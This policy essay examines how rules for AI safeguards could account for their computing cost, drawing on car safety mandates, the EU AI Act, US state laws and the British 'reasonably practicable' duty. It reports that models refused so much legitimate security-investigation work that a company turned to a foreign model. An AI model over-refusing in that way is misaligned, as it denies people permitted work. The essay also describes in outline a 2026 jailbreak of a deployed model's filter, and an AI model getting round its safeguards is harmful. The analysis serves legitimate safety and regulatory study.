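In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks, since a crash is less likely to hurt them. He used accident data from 1947 to 1965 to predict what death rates would have been without the new federal standards, and found that actual rates through 1972 roughly matched his predictions. Fewer car occupants died than predicted, but more pedestrians did. He concluded that the standards had saved no lives overall and had shifted some of the danger to people outside the car.

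The prediction depends heavily on the statistical model. John Graham and Steven Garber reanalysed the data in 1984 and found that reasonable changes to Peltzman's equations made the standards look effective. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used better data in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), comparing belt use and deaths across US states over time. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than NHTSA claimed, and saw no significant sign that belts made people drive more carelessly.

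The evidence is less favourable for equipment that changes how a car handles. In a trial with Munich taxis, drivers whose cars had antilock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as drivers without them. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) followed drivers in Washington state who acquired airbags and antilock brakes, and found no significant reduction in their collisions or injuries. Riskier driving seems unlikely to cancel out the full benefit of the standards as a whole, but some drivers do seem to offset part of the extra safety by driving less carefully. Simons and colleagues' estimate of 40,099 lives saved may be somewhat too high, because the usual method calculates how many more people would have died in the crashes that happened, and doesn't subtract deaths from crashes that bolder driving caused.

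AI companies have more room to respond this way than drivers do, because a company with a good filter can release a model it would otherwise have held back. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, which it launched with nearly all biology queries blocked instead of waiting. The public got a useful product sooner, but the filter then had to contain a more dangerous model. If Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without a filter, comparing the model with and without its filter would overstate how much safer the filter made the world.

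### Trees don't adapt

Attackers adapt to AI safeguards, but trees and other crash hazards don't adapt to stronger car doors. A door beam that protected people in side impacts in 1975 still does, and NHTSA can publish the exact speed and angle of a crash test without making real crashes worse. If a regulator published the prompts that a filter had to block, attackers would know to try others, and a company could pass by blocking only the published ones. The running cost of a filter also includes the work of keeping up with attackers, an expense with no equivalent for a steel beam, which only makes the car burn more fuel.

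Car buyers get much of the protection from safety equipment themselves, unlike people who pay for a weapons filter, so a few extra dollars for fuel are easier to accept.

The largest difference between vehicle mandates and AI safeguards is in the evidence. NHTSA has recorded every fatal crash in the United States since 1975, and 39,254 people died in such crashes in 2024. It can compare vehicles that have a new device with similar ones that don't, and find out within a few years whether its forecast was right. An AI filter that halved a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic would be harder to evaluate, because twenty years would most likely pass without an epidemic whether or not the filter was used.

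## How do today's AI rules treat the cost of safeguards?

AI law is new, and few of its texts mention the cost of safeguards. Courts have not yet had time to interpret it, whereas they have had decades to work out what "feasible" means for factories and "practicable" for cars. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to reduce risks, while the main American state laws require them to publish plans. In June 2026 the US government used export law, rather than any rule on safeguards, to get Anthropic to tighten a filter.

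### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models like Claude and GPT. The developer of a high-risk system must reduce its risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design, add controls "where appropriate" for risks it can't eliminate, and make sure the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9* doesn't mention cost. A stricter earlier draft would have required developers to reduce risks as far as possible.

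OSHA has to show that a limit is both technically and economically feasible, but Article 9 mentions only technical feasibility. Taken literally, it is stricter than American workplace law. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers were technically feasible despite their 23.7% overhead, so a company couldn't cite financial losses as a reason not to run similar ones. But the article covers only risks that a developer may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and a company could argue that doubling its computing isn't reasonable. No court has had to decide, because the article doesn't apply yet.

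The text applies more easily to false refusals than to computing use, because it requires developers to test that a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose. A hospital triage assistant that refuses to discuss overdoses fails at its purpose, even if its filter uses very little computing.

The EU postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write technical standards, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. The engineers on that committee may therefore decide how much computing is reasonable.

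The Act's general-purpose rules cover the models behind popular chatbots. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission could start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

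Article 55 doesn't specify safeguards; the details are in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers who sign it accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. In early 2025 that might have meant classifiers with an overhead of 23.7%, while a year later it would have meant a filter that worked at least as well with an overhead of about 1%. This wording lets the requirement change as overhead falls, without an amendment. The requirement would also change if overhead rose, because the Code sets no limit on it. If the best protection against misbehaving agents turned out to be a monitor that rereads every session, signatories might have to run one.

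The Code also says that mitigation should be proportionate to the risk, but this standard doesn't account for how much computing the mitigation needs. If two filters reduce a risk equally and one needs twenty times as much computing, a regulator can't use the size of the risk to decide which to require. Another passage partly fills this gap. If a developer shows that a different method is at least as safe and more efficient, it counts as an advance in the state of the art, and other companies should consider adopting it.

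The Code is more explicit about lost capability. It encourages developers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that this precision takes more technical effort. Anthropic blocked almost every biology question when it launched Fable 5, which was crude by that standard.

Smaller companies can comply in simplified ways. The Code's only example is an exemption from some reporting, which reduces paperwork but not computing. A start-up with a dangerous model would still have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

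Each developer makes the first judgement about how much protection is enough. It writes a framework with its own criteria for what is acceptable, which it must show to the EU's AI Office and reassess at least once a year. The AI Office can disagree, and signing the Code doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe how the developer applies mitigations and how it reviews them before releasing a model. The law doesn't require a filter or set a minimum strength for one, and the framework doesn't have to cover cost.

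New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, are also built around published frameworks. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies choose which safeguards to promise, and an auditor can check whether a company runs a filter it promised.

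Under these laws, developers weigh the cost of safeguards themselves, mostly in private. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so vague promises are safer for companies than specific ones. A company that commits to running a classifier on every reply has to keep doing so or publish a revised framework with its reasons, while one that commits to "appropriate monitoring" can switch to a weaker filter whenever it runs short of computing power.

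### What official cost estimates count

Governments often estimate what a rule will cost before they adopt it. For AI rules, they have mostly counted people's time. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes an estimate for California privacy rules that cover automated decisions. The state's economists expected a business to spend 120 hours on its first risk assessment, at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Letting consumers opt out of automated decisions would take 240 to 360 hours of programming, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810. In later years, each of these costs would fall to between 15% and 30% of the first year's.

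The second example is a reporting rule for powerful models that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if all 15 reported. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers, that would cost each company about $33,500 a year. A filter with 1% overhead would cost the invented company from the break-even calculation, which spends $2 billion a year on computing, $20 million a year, about 600 times as much.

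The Commerce Department was right to leave computing out of its cost estimates, because its rule required only reports. But the same kind of estimate would miss nearly all the cost of a rule that required filters.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act came slightly closer to counting a running cost. It estimated that human oversight of a high-risk system would cost users roughly €5,000 to €8,000 for each year they run it. This too is a labor cost, and none of the three estimates includes inference overhead.

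Estimates of hours aren't very reliable either. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Trade groups thought the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. AEI's author asked three chatbots, and their answers for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company. Inference overhead should be easier to estimate than paperwork, since a company's own systems record how much computing each classifier uses.

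### The June 2026 export controls

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can show a model to the government up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). The government and the developer would also choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. Because the system is voluntary, it doesn't require anyone to run a safeguard.

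Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Officials had told the company that the release would be the first test of the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

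Trump adviser David Sacks wrote in a post that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is clearly serious. A White House official told Politico that the government used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

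Anthropic's side gives a different account. A source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, demanded that the company take down both Fable and Mythos within 90 minutes, and gave no details of the threat. Another source said the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

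The Commerce Department's letter that afternoon barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It added that treating every developer this way would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This prediction serves Anthropic's interests, but it is plausible because nobody has yet built a filter without narrow jailbreaks.

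The letter's stated concern was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lawyers doubted that export law reached this far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Fable's users see its answers but not its parameters or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government would probably reply that enough answers can be used to train a copy. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

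Whatever its legal merits, export law was poorly suited to judging a filter. It governs who may receive a technology and sets no standard for how well a safeguard must work or how many harmless requests it may block.

On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 had the looser safeguards, but it came back first because the government had approved its users. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the final letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to bring the controls back, as Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export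 Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

That list doesn't include the stricter classifier that Anthropic had trained in the meantime. But officials had told the company that the restrictions would end once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks had also asked for a fix from the start. In practice, Anthropic probably needed the new classifier to get Fable back.

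### Did anyone weigh the extra refusals?

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but didn't publish how many more. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tried both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers didn't consider the old filter weak.

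Officials gave only security reasons for imposing and lifting the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to. Neither statement suggests that anybody estimated how much a stricter filter would burden programmers.

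The U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from two Democrats and two Republicans, asked the department twelve questions about its legal authority, evidence and criteria, but none about false refusals. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) came closer to the issue later, in August, when they warned that American AI companies might be "overcorrecting" in response to an unpredictable government. They cited a company that OpenAI's models had broken into during a test that went wrong. The company tried to investigate the break-in with American models, but they refused so much of the work that it had to use a Chinese one.

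Whether the fix was worthwhile would have depended mainly on how much risk it removed. If older models could already do everything the bypass allowed, the fix removed almost no risk, and even a small number of extra refusals was too many. If the bypass gave people Mythos's full hacking abilities, as officials told reporters, the benefit of the fix could have far outweighed the extra refusals.

The published evidence favours Anthropic. Amazon's researchers got Fable to write code exploiting one vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But Anthropic ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report, and the government hasn't published its own analysis.

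The two sides may also have been judging different risks. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a national security threat because they didn't reach the level of Mythos. That is a judgement about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed completely, whereas Anthropic was judging what this particular failure had let through. An official worried about complete failure will want a wide safety margin even against trivial jailbreaks, because the next one might not be trivial. That is a reasonable argument for a strict filter, but it applies to the whole filter and not especially to the behaviour Anthropic was made to block.

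The shutdown probably disrupted users more than the new classifier has. For 18 days, Fable in effect refused every request. If traffic had been steady, a filter would have to block 4.9% of requests for a year (18 ÷ 365) to refuse as many. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, much as they do when a classifier triggers. Some of those affected were defenders, and Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering their work.

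### Rules made one company at a time

Deciding case by case has the advantage of speed. The government acted within a day of Amazon's warning, while OSHA takes years to write a health standard. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials believed, holding a public consultation first would have been reckless. Kessler told Congress that more regulation doesn't necessarily "equate" to more national security, and that may be true in an emergency.

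Officials who decide this way have little reason to care about false refusals. People would blame the Commerce Department for letting Fable back on the market if a criminal used it to shut down a power grid, but hardly anyone will blame the department if the filter interrupts a million harmless debugging sessions. A company that wants its product back on the market also has a strong reason to offer a stricter filter without arguing over the cost.

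Other developers can't tell from the decision how strict their safeguards must be, which gives them even more reason to block too much. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios, calling the result "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration. Kessler later said companies knew the department had tools to restrict their models if they didn't follow the executive order's voluntary process, so the process may not be voluntary in practice.

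Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks would make such decisions more predictable. The rating, from 0 to 4, depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes and how easy it is to find. Anthropic would give a 0 to any jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools, whatever its other scores. Based on the company's own test results, the June bypass would probably get a 0. Reviewers could raise a rating but never lower it, which builds in some caution. However, the scale measures only how serious a jailbreak is, so it can't be used to decide how many harmless requests a company should block to fix it.

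### Proposals for federal law

The five senators, like Anthropic, want a statute with public standards. Some proposals would change who has power over a model without addressing its safeguards. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled technology. The bill would remove one legal doubt about the June order, but officials would still have no standard for judging a filter.

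*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an outline for federal oversight, goes much further. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies to check compliance. The outline doesn't mention what the safeguards might cost. Laboratories pay for containment mostly for their dangerous work, but a chatbot's filter also has to run on harmless requests, such as those about recipes and homework. The cost of meeting an AI hazard level would therefore depend heavily on whether it required the same checks for every request or allowed a cascade.

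Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make it hard to repeat the June shutdown. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A narrow jailbreak would rarely meet that test, so a developer could keep using its existing filter while it argued about whether a stricter one was worthwhile. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

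In November, Amodei outlined stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of the direct burden of these measures would be staff time and delay, not inference.

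## How could a rule take running costs into account?

A large hypothetical developer earns $4 billion a year and spends half of it on inference. A small one earns $5 million and spends $4 million on inference, running an equally capable open-weight model. Both can install a filter today that adds 25% to inference costs. Engineers expect that in a year an equally protective filter will add only 1%. Today's filter would cost the large developer $500 million a year, which it could survive. It would cost the small one $1 million, which is all it has left for salaries. Next year's filter would cost the large developer $20 million a year and the small one $40,000.

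Suppose also that either filter would prevent $200 million of expected damage a year at the large developer and $400,000 at the small one. Today's filter then costs each developer 2.5 times the damage it prevents. The table shows how each would probably respond to six kinds of rule in the first year.

| Rule | Large developer | Small developer | Who is left exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome standard that ignores cost | Runs today's filter | Withdraws its model | Nobody the filter could protect |
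| Feasibility standard | Runs today's filter | Gets an exemption | Victims of attackers who use the small developer |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Waits | Waits | Victims of attackers who use either developer |
| British duty | Runs today's filter if the risk is high | Withdraws its model if the risk is high | Victims of attackers who use either, if the risk is rated low |
| Safeguards must use 20% as much computing as the model | Runs today's filter | Withdraws its model | Nobody at first, but the rule doesn't test protection |
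| Strict duties for dangerous models only | Runs today's filter if its model is rated dangerous | Withdraws its model if it is rated dangerous | Victims of models wrongly rated safe |

A year later, every rule except the fixed share would allow both developers to run the 1% filter, provided that somebody has built it.

### Who gains from a cheaper filter?

Under the outcome standard, the large developer saves $480 million a year once it has the cheaper filter, so it has a strong reason to pay for the research. Under cost-benefit analysis, it spends nothing while the only filter costs $500 million and has to start spending $20 million when the cheaper one becomes available, so a developer that cared only about profit would prefer that nobody invented the cheaper filter. The small developer has the same incentive under a feasibility standard that exempts it.

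Cost-benefit analysis can also go wrong if the regulator examines each developer separately. The small developer's filter costs $1 million and prevents $400,000 of damage, so it isn't worth having on its own. But if a tenth of the attackers stopped by the large developer's filter move to the small developer, they bring $20 million of expected damage. The small developer's filter is then worth about 20 times its cost. Exempting the small developer under a feasibility standard would leave people exposed to the same $20 million of damage.

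### The British duty

British employers must reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal defined the phrase in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when part of an underground road gave way. The legal charity CASCAIDr's summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), explains that the mine owner was liable for failing to secure the roof and sides of every such road unless it could prove that securing them was not reasonably practicable. The court told owners to compare the risk with the "sacrifice" of money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and allowed them to omit a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

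Many of the mine's roads were sound and needed no extra support. The relevant cost was therefore that of securing the dangerous section, half of which already had timber supports, rather than of propping up every road. A developer similarly exaggerates the cost of a filter if it assumes that the largest classifier must run on every conversation when a cascade would do.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the duty, starts by presuming that the employer will take the precaution. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable") gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously wouldn't be.

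Neither the courts nor HSE has a formula for the cases in between, but HSE describes a rule of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from a 1987 inquiry into a new power station. Costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. At a ratio of 2.5, the two developers could omit today's filter if the risk to the public were low, but would have to run it if the risk were high. If k is the permitted ratio, the break-even risk becomes

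C ÷ (k × r × L)

In the epidemic example, a factor of ten would mean that the filter with 24% overhead had to run if the yearly risk were above about 1 in 46,000, instead of 1 in 4,600.

The comparison in *Edwards* doesn't include the owner's wealth, so the small developer couldn't escape the duty by showing that it was poor. It could subtract from the filter's cost any savings the filter brought, such as less fraud on its service. Bampton (2025) notes in a conference talk on the duty that the owner must make the calculation before the accident. A developer would therefore need to have its reasons ready when it released a model.

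Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) evaluates a precaution and recognises it as good practice before treating it as compulsory, even if a few careful employers have already adopted it. For a new technology without established good practice, employers follow any existing practice that fits, then compare the cost of going further with the remaining risk. HSE also accepts that fully upgrading old equipment may not be reasonably practicable, but it may still expect a partial upgrade. For an AI developer, a partial upgrade could mean running an expensive filter only on the subjects where misuse would do the most harm.

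The main complaint about the duty is that nobody knows what counts as "gross", so people act cautiously. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government, reported that the way companies and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. The government accepted the review's finding that the system is "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious" (UK Parliament, *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026). It has also issued nine principles on applying the duty and a related environmental standard, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. If nuclear inspectors still need such guidance after decades of practice, an AI regulator would probably need numerical benchmarks from the start.

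### A fixed share of computing

Most proposals to reserve a fixed share of resources concern safety research rather than filters. OpenAI pledged in 2023 that over four years it would use 20% of the computing it had secured by then for work on controlling superintelligent AI. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) proposed that large technology companies and public funders devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, as TIME reported when the first version came out.

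The most detailed proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to slow AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers use at least 70% of their computing for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Developers would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so a company that used the 25% for capability research would be giving its discoveries to competitors. An auditor therefore wouldn't need to decide whether each project was really about safety.

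A fixed share is attractive because the auditor counts chip-hours, so a company can't escape the requirement by disputing the risk. Under cost-benefit analysis or the British duty, the company can hire experts to say that an epidemic is ten times less likely than the regulator thinks. Lifland and colleagues think a limit on the risk itself would be ideal, but they consider risk assessments subjective and so more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. They call computing shares "imperfect proxies" for lower risk.

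*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to fixing safety research's share of computing before anyone knows how well the research will work. In the paper's model, a constant share does nearly as well as the best constant share chosen with full knowledge, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. Doing more of the safety computing early works better still. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during a period of rapid progress, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, so they illustrate the trade-off and are not forecasts.

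A fixed share makes much less sense for filters, because it can penalize a developer for improving one. Suppose a rule had required safeguards to use at least 10% as much computing as the model they guard. Anthropic's exchange classifier would have passed, since it used 1.5 times as much as the previous system, or about 36% of the model's computing if that system's overhead was 23.7%. The production-grade filter that Cunningham and colleagues built next would have broken the rule, because it used less than a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier, or under 1% of the model's. Yet testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the newer filter, although the numbers were small.

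With the 20% share in the table, the large developer would have to spend $400 million a year on safeguards even after the 1% filter became available. It might spend the extra $380 million on something useful, such as monitors for agents. It could also run the same classifier on every conversation twenty times, which would add no protection but would satisfy an auditor who only counts chip-hours.

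Safeguards' share of a company's total computing is an even worse measure of protection. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give two invented examples. In the first, serving customers takes 19% of the company's computing and safeguard classifiers take 4%. In the second, after the company moves computing from research to customers, the figures are 51% and 11%. The classifiers' share nearly triples, but they still use about a fifth as much computing as serving customers does, and conversations are no better protected.

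A research share avoids most of this problem because researchers who find a more efficient method can use the spare computing for another experiment, whereas spare computing would do little to improve a filter that already stops nearly all attacks.

### Duties that rise with capability

A rule can also depend on what a model can do. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for national requirements of this kind, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release.

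This design imposes the cost of the filter only on developers whose models are capable enough to help an attacker. The small developer's model is as capable as the large developer's, so it needs the same protection, however few customers it has. If its model were too weak to help an attacker, the small developer could skip the filter without putting anyone at risk.

The regulator has to measure capability properly, though. Existing thresholds mostly count the computing used to train a model. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a model trained with a hundredth of the computing of another may match its ability by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at each problem. A regulator should therefore test a model with the tools and the amount of inference that a customer could buy, and test it again when the developer raises those limits.

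Capability determines which developers have to act, but not how much computing they have to devote to safety. A rule could set that amount as a fixed share. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers devote 25% of their computing to safety once a model reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The post puts GPT-6 Astra at 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs, but what a reactor needs is a weak guide to what an AI company needs. Attaching an outcome standard to each level of capability instead would avoid rewarding waste.

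### Deadlines and interim measures

Because the cheaper filter will be available in a year, the regulator could announce an outcome standard now and enforce it in twelve months. Both developers could then comply at an overhead of 1%, but attackers would face no filter during that year, and the expected damage would be $200.4 million.

Interim measures can reduce that damage, much as respirators did while lead smelters installed ventilation. The large developer might refuse all virology questions until the precise filter is ready. Suppose this prevents $100 million of damage, half the total, and costs users $30 million in lost answers. Running today's filter instead would prevent another $100 million of damage but cost an extra $470 million. Each extra dollar of prevented damage would then cost $4.70, compared with $2.50 if there were no interim measure, so good interim measures weaken the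 case for requiring an expensive filter immediately. Users who need the blocked answers would bear most of the burden, which is a reason to give the measure an end date.

The main duty should also start on a fixed date, because developers have little reason to build the cheap filter if the duty starts only when that filter exists. They may still spend some of the time before that date lobbying for an extension, as carmakers did over automatic braking.

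The regulator then has to keep the standard current. HSE expects employers to review new methods from time to time and adopt those whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate. It also accepts looser controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is less serious than people thought. Both practices would matter for AI. A filter's overhead and value can change within months, so a yearly review seems about right.

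### Should duties wait until AI can automate compliance?

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas suggest that some AI laws should take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They call this condition an "automatability trigger".

One proposed example is a law against exporting models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen, which would apply to models trained with more than $10 million of computing. Testing for this ability now relies heavily on human experts, whom a small company may not be able to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to produce at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, cost at most $10,000 per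 model, be available to every company on fair terms, and produce a summary that a person could check.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, describe the trigger as a trade in which people who want regulation agree to wait and people who oppose it commit to accepting it later. The price cap also keeps the law from favouring large companies. They acknowledge that a hostile official could delay the finding, and that a dangerous capability might arrive before the cheap test does. They add that AI can't shorten a mandatory waiting period or replace tests that require people.

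The idea works much better for paperwork than for running costs. AI makes paperwork cheaper by replacing hours of human work with a little computing, whereas a filter is already automatic and its expense comes from computing. Taken literally, the trigger would apply to today's 25% filter immediately, because the filter checks conversations without human work. AI can still reduce a filter's cost indirectly by helping engineers design a better one, but nobody can say how quickly.

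O'Keefe and Frazier also argue that AI too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk. That is plausible for general ability, but a model can become dangerous long before anyone has built a good filter for it, as Fable 5 did in biology.

A regulator could adapt the idea by starting the duty when a filter with at most 2% overhead passes a set of attack tests. Developers, however, would then control when the duty began. An independent company can sell a tool that fills in forms, but the most efficient filters use probes, and only the developer of a closed model can build probes for it and measure their overhead. A developer could avoid the duty by not trying to build such a filter, or by not publishing the result. The duty would therefore need a latest starting date that applied even if no such filter had appeared.

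Automation may turn some paperwork into a running cost. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) expect algorithms to keep AI systems compliant throughout their life cycles, adjusting them as conditions change. Those algorithms would need computing power, though perhaps not much. *KNOX* (2026) tests a system that uses secure hardware to certify a record of what an AI agent plans to do, so that a regulator can detect departures from the plan. Producing the record took about 4.5 milliseconds, at most 0.1% of the computing the agent used for planning.

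### Help for small developers

The 4.5 milliseconds barely changed with the amount of work, so the percentage was smallest for the largest model. Filters of a fixed size also add proportionally more computing to small models, which puts their developers at a disadvantage.

The simplest way to help small developers is to exempt them based on revenue or number of users. This would save the small developer $1 million in the first year, but attackers could use its model instead of the large developer's. An exemption based on capability is safer. If a small developer with a dangerous model can't afford a filter, the alternatives are to help it pay or to keep it from offering the model.

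A government or an industry group could train a classifier and give it away. If training costs $5 million and 500 small developers share the classifier, that works out to $10,000 per developer. They would still have to pay to run it, so sharing today's filter would leave the small developer with nearly all of its $1 million bill. A jailbreak that gets past the shared classifier at one company will also probably work at the other 499. Attackers could download a published classifier and practise against it in private, unless it were offered only as an online service.

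Companies can share a probe only if they run the same model, because a probe is fitted to one model's internal activations. Many small companies run the same few open-weight models, so someone could build one probe for each model. A company that had retrained its copy would need to check that the probe still worked.

The cloud company that hosts the model could also run the filter. Suppose a chip to run it costs $3 an hour, or about $26,000 a year, and a small developer needs it only 2% of the time. Renting its own chip all year would waste 98% of the money, but a host could share one chip among fifty such customers. Ansari found that 15 of 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference already have a commercial basis at large providers.

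That finding assumes a cooperative company and users of low or medium skill. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Retraining a model can remove the safeguards inside it, but checks on the host's platform can survive. Those checks raise the privacy problem again, because another company reads users' conversations. A rule would also have to cover every large host, or developers who disliked the filter would move to a host without it.

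### Checking a claim that a safeguard costs too much

If a rule takes cost into account, developers have a reason to exaggerate it. The regulator can check the overhead by running a random sample of real traffic with and without the safeguard on the same chips and comparing the chip time. It also needs to know how much traffic each stage of a cascade passes to the next, what the developer actually pays for computing, and how much the safeguard saves the developer elsewhere.

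A developer could inflate its reported overhead without inventing any numbers. Suppose an efficient classifier would add 15% to the model's computing if it read everything, but a probe sends it only 6% of traffic. The overhead is then 0.9%. A developer that hasn't updated the classifier or tuned its software might need three times as much computing, as Anthropic once did, which raises the overhead to 2.7%. If it also sets the probe to send the classifier 30% of traffic, the overhead rises to 13.5%. If it then values the classifier's computing at the price customers pay and the model's at the cost of the chips, which in this example is half that price, it can report 27%.

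Measuring the running system would reveal only the last of these tricks. To catch the others, the regulator needs engineers who can judge whether a competent team would have built the system that way, and results from other developers for comparison. It should also ask which classifiers the developer would run even without the rule, for instance to keep rivals from copying its model, because the rule doesn't add those costs.

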